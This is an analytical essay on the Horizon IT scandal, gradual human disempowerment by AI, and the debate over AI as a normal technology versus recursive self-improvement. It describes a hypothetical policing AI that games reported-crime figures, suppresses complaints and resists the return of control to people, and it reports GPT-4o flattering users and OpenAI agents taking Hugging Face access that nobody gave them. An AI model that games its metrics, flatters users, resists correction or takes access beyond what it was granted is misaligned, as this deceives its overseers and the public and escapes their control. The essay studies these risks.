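In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, in its British branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the branches. They entered every sale and payment into Horizon and regularly compared the cash in the branch with the total it calculated. If there was too little cash, the Post Office told them to make up the difference.

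Sometimes Horizon showed a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 the screen froze at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, while the manager was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. She pressed Enter four times, and Horizon recorded a delivery each time. Its total included £32,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, saw a £2,000 shortfall double while she followed instructions from the Post Office's helpline. It later grew to about £36,000. Subpostmasters who could not explain a shortfall or pay it often signed accounts that did not match their cash, which is the crime of false accounting. Hamilton pleaded guilty to it, and prosecutors dropped a theft charge.

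The Post Office investigated and prosecuted many of these cases itself, although it was also demanding the money. According to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted over Horizon shortfalls, and courts convicted hundreds of them. Some went to prison, and others lost their homes or went bankrupt. Hyde's *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (2026) counts at least seven suicides, and the public inquiry said there may have been 13 or more.

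### Correct unless proved otherwise

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the rule was abolished after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that it "serves no useful purpose". Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

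The Law Commission had reasoned that most computer errors are either obvious or come from mistakes in the data people enter, but Horizon's faults were often neither. A defendant could in principle rebut the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of known faults, and helpline staff told many callers that nobody else had their problem.

The presumption also doesn't help a court judge how likely a fault is once a shortfall has appeared, because even a program with a good general record can cause many of the shortfalls that are investigated. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 12,000 branches balance their accounts monthly and the software creates a large false shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals a similar sum each year, there are 12 real ones. The program would then be right 99.99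 per cent of the time and still be wrong in more than half of the cases that reach an investigator.

### Twenty years to undo it

Journalists made the problem public. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, according to its article *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. That year, subpostmasters formed a campaign group led by Alan Bates. Under pressure from members of parliament, the Post Office hired independent investigators, but it dismissed them in 2015.

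Bates and 554 others then sued. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money opposing them. In December 2019 the claimants settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal costs and repaying the investors who had funded the case. Days later, a High Court judge, Mr Justice Fraser, ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied.

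The judgment did not overturn any convictions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39, including Hamilton's, but most of those convicted had not appealed. A television drama about Bates in January 2024 caused a public outcry, and by the end of May Parliament had passed an Act that quashed the remaining Post Office convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland all at once. Scotland passed its own Act. The Westminster Act left out about 100 subpostmasters whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted over benefits fraud with the Post Office's support. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the department was slow to review their cases.

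Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has led a public inquiry that heard 298 witnesses over 226 days of hearings, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). He published the first volume of his report, on the human cost and compensation, in July 2025. A year later, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026) that the other five volumes would be published together and were still some months away. They had not appeared by mid-November 2026. Police are waiting for them before recommending charges over the Post Office's conduct, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

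By 30 September 2026 the compensation schemes had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The claimants far outnumber the people prosecuted, because thousands of others had paid for losses that never happened.

### The presumption today

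The presumption is still in force, although the convictions have been quashed. The government asked for evidence about it between January and April 2025, but in September 2026 its website still listed the consultation as closed, with no outcome. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls for urgent reform and says the presumption rested on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, told Computer Weekly that courts should have regular reviews and disclosure of a system's technical performance.

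According to the *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, bringing back the old rule would not be enough. Police and courts now use trained models with probabilistic outputs, such as systems that identify suspects from biometric data. Such a model could be correctly certified as "working properly" and still give a wrong answer in a particular case.

In July 2026 ministers also promised a law that would let police use AI to review and summarise evidence. The Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* says an average fraud case contains more than 4 million documents, so police need some kind of help. But many Horizon defendants never received documents about known faults. If an AI tool overlooked such a document, the effect on a defendant could be the same, perhaps without anyone realising it was missing.

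### What deference did

Horizon could not fine or imprison anyone. Investigators, prosecutors and juries made those decisions, but they based them on its figures, often with no sign of where the supposedly stolen money had gone. Williams, in *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, blamed "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's dependability. People can therefore lose control of decisions to ordinary software in practice if institutions stop checking its answers.

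The subpostmasters could still get the result reversed because people who did not depend on the Post Office could help them. Journalists could publish, a judge could order documents to be disclosed, and voters could embarrass members of parliament into acting. Horizon could not learn from its critics or find new ways to defend its figures. Even so, the reversal took two decades, and some victims died before it came.

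### When institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose this kind of influence throughout society as AI takes over more work, even if no AI system seeks power or disobeys its users. Making each system do what its makers intend would therefore not be enough to prevent this loss.

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also do so without trying, because companies need workers and customers, armies need soldiers, and even brutal governments have needed human guards and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence on people may do more than elections to keep institutions serving them, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

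In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. If AI did most jobs more cheaply, companies would have less reason to employ people and, as wages fell, less reason to make things for them. A company might prefer to keep people in charge of important decisions, but it could lose business to faster competitors if it did.

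Rising wages would not prove that workers were safe. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified model in which AI gradually takes over every task. In the model, which is based on work by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. People who judged the danger by their pay would feel secure for much of the time they had to act.

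Governments depend on people for taxes, administration and force. The historian Charles Tilly argued that this need pushed rulers to be more responsive to their subjects. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and crowds can bring down a government. A state that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have less to fear from soldiers or crowds.

The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Oil money pays for generous public services in Saudi Arabia and Oman, so *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, is wrong to say that most of their citizens, like most Venezuelans, live in abject poverty. But they have little say over their governments, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway also has a great deal of oil but remains a democracy. It had strong democratic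 institutions before it found the oil, so the order may matter a lot.

The argument about culture is the most speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, and beliefs that destroyed their followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most stories and opinions, harmful ideas could survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody character called Sydney. People posted its conversations online and journalists wrote about them, so the character entered the training text of later models. Other companies' models could then imitate it after a few lines of prompting. Sydney's spread did little damage, and it happened because people found the character interesting.

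### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm, though people might hope that a healthy government could correct a bad economy or that public opinion could correct a bad government. Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies could use theirs to oppose limits on replacing workers, then spend more on lobbying as replacing workers earns them more.

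Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose AI has taken most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. People can buy food again, but they now rely on the government's payments, and the government no longer needs their taxes. A government that wanted to silence its critics could threaten them more easily. The payments may still be worth making, since the alternative might be hunger, but they are a poor substitute for political power.

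*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline would begin with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its example is social media, where it claims recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results. The evidence is weaker than this claim suggests. Whittlestone and Clarke note that researchers disagree about whether recommendations make people more polarised, and that only the companies have access to the data needed to settle the question.

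### A police force with excellent figures

Clarke and Whittlestone, developing an idea of Paul Christiano's, imagine a policing system trained to reduce reported crime. Their example also illustrates how people could lose control of one public service. If 1,000 crimes occur and victims report 60 per cent of them, reported crime is 600. A system that prevents 100 crimes lowers the figure to 540. A system that lets crime rise to 1,100, but discourages complaints until victims report only 40 per cent, lowers it to 440, so training that rewards a low figure favours this system even though it is worse.

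At first the AI might really reduce crime, so the authorities would rely on it more and train fewer officers. Later it might hide its failures and suppress complaints. Any attempt to return control to people would then make reported crime rise, which would look like proof that people were worse at the job. It could also lead the system to resist, because its training penalised rises in reported crime.

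Human police have produced a milder version of this. In 2014 inspectors found that forces in England and Wales had failed to record about one in five of the crimes people reported to them, and a parliamentary committee partly blamed numerical targets. Statisticians had become suspicious partly because recorded crime was falling faster than crime measured by a separate household survey. An AI system could not keep up the deception for long unless it could also influence such surveys, which is why Clarke and Whittlestone imagine it eventually manipulating the media and education. That takes far more ability than losing complaints, and a government could make it harder by keeping the survey independent of the police system.

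### Shares, votes and AI advisers

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could own the machines and become wealthier while losing influence. If AI makes companies far more productive, shareholders get richer, and governments can tax them to support everyone else.

Suppose people direct 90 per cent of the economy's resources and AI systems direct 10 per cent. The human-directed part grows by 3 per cent a year and the AI-directed part by 15 per cent. After 20 years people direct about half of the total, and after 40 years about a tenth, even though the resources they direct have more than tripled.

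But shareholders in the faster-growing companies would share in that growth, and they could dismiss a board that ignored them. The calculation describes a loss of power only if owners have stopped making real decisions, perhaps because any company that waited for them fell behind. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landowning aristocrats lost power to industrialists despite starting with most of the wealth. The comparison supports the claim that early ownership does not guarantee lasting power, but the aristocrats lost to other people, over several generations, and many of their families are still rich.

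People would also keep their votes and the right to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues answer that politicians might rely on AI systems to tell them what laws to pass and even what existing law means. Sienicki and Sienicki also accept that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence.

Horizon supports the objection. In 2024 Parliament used its formal authority against a publicly owned company and quashed the convictions, although the people who benefited had no special economic importance. Retired people are another awkward case for Kulveit and colleagues. They do little paid work, but many governments treat them generously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that younger workers support pensions because they expect to need them, and that elections are secure partly because soldiers and officials would refuse to help cancel them. If automated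 forces obeyed whoever held office, a leader could ignore a lost election more easily. That would be a person seizing power, and a country could guard against it by keeping people in command of its police and army.

AI could also help people defend their interests. A subpostmaster in 2005 with a capable AI adviser might have found others with the same unexplained losses, and would have had help demanding the right documents. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people faithfully and can keep up with other AI systems. They don't explain how an ordinary person could check that a delegate was faithful, or what happens if the company on the other side of a dispute supplies it. An adviser also can't replace lost bargaining power. It can draft a union's demands, but a strike achieves little if the employer no longer needs the workers.

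The argument also depends on AI progress continuing while people lose ground. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, says they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress, because voters could elect governments to restrict AI or companies could be left with too few customers. Kulveit and colleagues would expect countries that held back to fall behind those that didn't, so they call for international agreements. Competition creates that pressure, but it has not forced every country to abandon expensive pensions or limits on working hours.

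Kulveit and colleagues do not put a probability on their scenario, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand control to AI in a way that leads to human extinction. For that to happen, AI-run businesses would have to outbid people for land and energy until food became unaffordable, and governments would have to do nothing about it. The case for a gradual loss of influence is much stronger than the case for those further steps.

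### Models and measurements

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) uses an economic model to examine whether AI would replace workers slowly. In companies that combine people and machines, the human share can fall smoothly as AI improves. But if some companies in an industry already use only machines and others use only people, a small improvement in AI can suddenly wipe out the all-human companies. A long period of stable employment would then offer little protection against sudden job losses. The model describes a simplified economy and does not establish which kind of industry will be common.

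*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for an early, personal form of disempowerment. It counts a conversation as risky if it could distort the user's picture of reality, or lead them to judgements or actions that did not reflect their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk, though the rate was higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably, and this same weakness in human ratings led GPT-4o to flatter its users.

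The study connects these conversations to the larger argument through work people do with AI assistants. If people working with an assistant outperform people working alone, but their output reflects their values less well, competition could spread this way of working before machines replace anyone. The study did not measure whether that is happening. Conversations with one company's chatbot also cannot show whether governments or employers need people less.

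Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching broader signs, including labour's share of national income and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. Labour's share is already in the national accounts. It was about 60 per cent in the United States, and there was no evidence in their 2025 figures for it that the process had begun. Nobody publishes a comparable count of decisions, and one would be hard to compile because a manager who approves whatever the software recommends is still recorded as the person who decided.

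## Electricity: the argument that AI will remain a normal technology

People would lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe only if companies and governments handed a great deal of work to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that to take decades, with people in control throughout. One of their main comparisons is with electricity, which took about forty years to transform factories.

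### A motor in place of the steam engine

A steam-powered factory usually had one engine. It turned long metal shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the whole network turned all day, even when few machines were running, and that one broken shaft could stop every machine in a room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, and owners stacked several floors around the engine, as History News Network describes.

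American factories began using electric motors around 1883. At first, owners typically replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now draw its power from a dam upriver, but the work inside changed little. In plants that needed a lot of power, steam was often still cheaper.

The larger gains came when engineers gave each small group of machines, and eventually each machine, its own motor. Factories could then arrange their machines in the order that work passed through them. To do this, owners had to pay for a new building or rebuild the old one, retrain workers, and find out by experiment how to organise them. Owners whose shafts still worked had good reason to wait, and some plants kept their shafts until the 1960s.

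The economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to explain why computers seemed to be doing so little for productivity. In 1899 electric motors made up less than 5 per cent of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories, and they took roughly two more decades to reach half. David wrote that someone in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". According to Devine, output per hour in manufacturing grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and 3.1 per cent a year afterwards.

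David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this surge to the new kind of factory built around the motor. The timing fits this explanation, although much else changed in American industry after the First World War. David (1989) warned that his comparison between computers and electricity had many limitations if taken very literally.

### Invention, application and adoption

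Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't mean that AI is unimportant. They claim that invention, application and adoption each happen at their own speed. In Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, language models are an invention, a code editor built on one is an application, and adoption starts when people use the editor to make simple apps.

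A better model can appear overnight, but turning it into a tool a hospital can rely on takes much longer. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

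AI systems also gain practice more slowly outside the laboratory. AlphaZero mastered chess in hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because crashes can injure or kill people. Much of the knowledge in a company is unwritten, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each workplace.

Narayanan and Kapoor think control will stay with people and organisations because they decide how much power to give AI, however capable it becomes. They list many ordinary ways to keep that control. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. Limited permissions would let the agent refund customers but not open the payroll. A circuit breaker would stop the agent automatically if the day's refunds passed a set total, and a fail-safe would leave payments on hold if the agent broke down. The shop could also delay each payment by a day so that staff could reverse mistakes,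 and it could monitor refunds for unusual patterns and audit the records.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that having a person approve every decision is unlikely to work well, because the person soon starts approving everything without checking or the company loses business to a faster rival. It predicts that supervising AI will instead become a large part of people's jobs, much as factory workers went from doing physical work to running machines.

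Narayanan and Kapoor argue that markets would help keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Among companies developing self-driving cars, Waymo had the best safety record and did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that markets have worked less well for social media, since it is hard to prove which harms a recommendation system caused. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, a large omission from an argument about who will hold power.

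OpenAI's experience in 2026 partly supports the argument that AI will remain a normal technology. Its proponents had predicted that organisations would shut down and redesign a system that ignored the obvious limits of its task, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping its authority. They had also written that a system would need to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. But in July OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them, and ordinary controls help only if people apply them to a research test as carefully as to a product.

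### Resilience or restriction

Slow adoption limits how quickly AI can change an economy, but criminals can use AI to attack a hospital's computers without the reorganisation that a factory needs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson had agreed with them about jobs but thought that AI's dangers in computer security and biology justified extraordinary measures by governments.

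"AI as Normal Technology" calls a government measure more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Limits on which models a company may release could do all of these things. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that such limits would work for long. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones.

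"AI as Normal Technology" recommends resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks wherever they come from. For computer security, that includes paying people to report flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power companies use AI to test their own systems. For biology, it includes checking orders for synthetic DNA. Freely available programs have for years found software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders have used them to repair their own systems. The US government once tried to restrict encryption because criminals could use it, but encryption later made online banking possible.

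The essay acknowledges a weakness in its recommendation. Resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the essay considers the US government bad at all of this. Amodei, who wants stronger action, also calls the policy process "slow and rickety" and thinks its first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Even if restrictions can achieve only a few months' delay, that might still be valuable to a hospital that is repairing its computers. The essay accepts that early access for defenders could help in this way, so its disagreement with Amodei is mainly about restrictions meant to last.

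Most of the essay is about people who misuse AI. An AI system that acted against its users could also cause harm before it was widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor think the defences against misuse would help here too. Many of them would, because fixing a security flaw stops every attacker from using it, but they would not help much against a system that already had legitimate access.

### A market, a library or an agent?

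Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans made a related argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, March 2025). They see a large model as a new way for people to use what others have written and made, like print or a market, whose prices condense what thousands of buyers and sellers know. On this view, asking what a model wants is as odd as asking what a library wants. *The AI Two-Step* reports that Farrell and Shalizi trace the idea of a rogue AI taking over the world back to science fiction, and prefer to ask how AI will change existing institutions such as bureaucracies.

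The idea of AI as an agent that chooses its own actions can come from science fiction and still be right. The description of AI as a way to use human knowledge fits a chatbot that summarises a report much better than it fits a coding agent, which chooses its next command based on the results of the last one. Both descriptions can be true of the same system. OpenAI's agents drew on a great deal of human knowledge about hacking when they broke into Hugging Face, but no human had chosen the target.

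Social technologies are not always easy to control either. People ran the Post Office, yet those it wrongly accused on the basis of Horizon's figures needed twenty years to put that right.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

AI has reached people faster than electric motors reached factories. The figures for its use come from different kinds of sources, and the companies themselves reported those in the last three rows below.

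| Measure | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI | From 18% to 22% in eight months | Firms, in answer to a Census Bureau question |
| People who use ChatGPT each week | About 500 million in April 2025; 800 million in October 2025 | OpenAI |
| New code at Google that includes accepted AI suggestions | Well over 30% in April 2025 | Google |
| Code added to Anthropic's software that Claude wrote | A few per cent before February 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Anthropic |

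The figure for US firms, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026, looks much more like gradual adoption than the other figures do. It is also the least connected to anyone selling AI, although each firm still decides for itself what counts as using AI.

A technology can have many users who use it only a little. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. Personal computers had reached 20 per cent of people after three years, but they were expensive and chatbots are often free, so the comparison does not show that AI is spreading faster in the ways that matter to an economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom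 had seen no effect from AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

The high share of code that AI writes at Anthropic is harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Its staff, though, are experts in the product, have strong reasons to use it and can check code by running it, so a hospital or law firm would probably take much longer. The share of code is also closer to a measure of adoption, like the share of factory power that came from electric motors, than to a measure of productivity. Engineers may accept thousands of lines that they would not have bothered to write themselves. But Anthropic makes AI, so faster work there could speed up AI development.

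### Electricity did no research on electricity

Electricity helped improve electrical equipment. Motors drove the machines that made parts for generators, and electric light let engineers work late. But people still had to design each new generator, because the old one could not.

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that intelligent machines could be different. If a machine surpassed people at every intellectual activity, it would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

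The conclusion is less certain than he thought, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. A machine twice as good at research would still progress more slowly if the next discovery were four times as hard.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when the process would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They look at algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Suppose a year of research raises efficiency from 100 to 200. If research adds 200 the next year, growth holds steady at 100 per cent. If it adds 150, growth slows to 75 per cent. If it adds 250 with the same staff and equipment, growth rises to 125 per cent, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

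In industries from farming to semiconductors, research has behaved like the slowing case, and growth has continued because people kept putting more effort into it. AI could behave differently because greater efficiency produces more capable models, which can then do more of the research. The strength of this loop is

a × b × c

Here a is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort, b is the proportional rise in research productivity when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score from many tests), and c is how much a gain in efficiency raises that score. The loop sustains itself if the product of a, b and c is greater than 1.

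Cunningham and colleagues put a at about 1 and c at about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds roughly 4.5 points to the index. So b would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that it has been around 9 per cent since coding agents came into use. That gives

1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

A loop of this strength can still add a lot. Very roughly, for every 100 units of progress that come from extra people and chips, AI adds 60, those 60 lead to 36 more, and so on, for a total of 250. But each addition is smaller than the one before, so progress would slow if the supply of people and chips stopped growing. If the product were above 1, each addition would be larger than the last.

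### How far to trust the 9 per cent

The calculation assumes that efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 2.5-fold and tenfold growth, which would give different answers.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Value of b needed for the loop to sustain itself | Strength of the loop if b is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% | 0.5 |
| Threefold | 15% | 0.6 |
| Tenfold | 7% | 1.2 |

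If the tenfold estimate is right, the loop is already sustaining itself. That estimate covers the whole process of making a model, while the two lower ones cover only the first stage of training. Another estimate for the whole process is 3.5-fold. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, which would weaken the loop. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The result is therefore much more useful for showing what needs measuring than as proof that no explosion has begun. Cunningham and colleagues call it rough and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

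The 9 per cent is the weakest number because nobody outside the companies can measure AI's contribution to research well. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about 4. Both figures are people's own estimates, and they are estimates of different things. People who finish code four times as fast may not make discoveries four times as fast.

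Anthropic has tried to measure the work more directly. In September 2026 it reported that Claude, supervised by people, "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. But the company's own models made the ratings, and a project that Claude leads can still depend on a person to choose the question.

AI doing a larger share of the work does not necessarily mean faster progress. Anthropic has said that it found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which may be compatible with Anthropic's finding if the speed-up is too recent to count as sustained. Even a lasting doubling would not prove that AI was speeding up its own development, because Anthropic also has more money, staff and chips than it used to.

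Growth could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI research cuts one of them to 5. The total falls from 100 to 55. Cutting that process to zero would lower the total only to 50, so further progress would depend on the process that AI had not improved.

Experiments are another limit, because a model that generates a hundred promising ideas in a morning still needs chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of its products. An acceleration might also be confined to work that computers can check, such as making code run faster, and do little for medicine or diplomacy.

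### Could AI redesign the factory?

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI research will gradually become more automated. They argue that a better AI design cannot remove limits outside the laboratory, such as the need to test a drug on patients or to learn how a particular company works.

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, disagrees. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years and to come out able to do the things that Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't. This reply depends almost entirely on the evidence that the loop will be strong.

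Another reply is that AI could help with its own adoption. Factory owners had to work out for themselves how to arrange a building around electric motors, but a capable AI system could help to redesign the work, write the software that connects it to a company's records and train the staff. Some of the delays that David described might then be much shorter. Others would remain, because an AI system cannot make a regulator approve a medical device or a customer trust one.

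*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that the view of AI as a normal technology is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it is no reason to think the view is false, and people who expect an explosion can have motives too.

### What would change their minds

In November 2025 the two camps set out where they agree in a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people at virtually everything, only faster and more cheaply. They all expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. The three contributors from the AI Futures Project gave 2030, 2033 and 2035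 as the years by which they thought it was as likely as not to exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to a reader's comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026. Some assistants can now do a lot of office work, but the joint essay sets a demanding standard of reliability. None of its authors would be very surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris in 2029.

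They have made two other testable predictions: that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-argued debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This counts somewhat against the prediction about persuasion but does not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly. A better test would be whether AI could persuade an employee to hand over a password when the employee knows they could lose their job for it.

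People who expect an explosion should become less confident if AI takes over most of the work in AI laboratories and progress hardly speeds up. That would suggest experiments, data or human judgement limit research more than they thought. A slow year would be weak evidence if a company had paused its training, as OpenAI did in 2026, or had run short of chips. If the AI Futures Project's ten years pass without the loop it expects, its forecast will have failed.

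Waiting for strong AGI to settle the dispute would be risky, since by then it might be too late to prepare. The joint essay therefore calls for openness about what AI companies can do, and all its authors agree that rapid, secret improvement in AI could be catastrophic. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could publish without revealing much, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on the share that goes to running AI models, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much companies rely on AI to do research.
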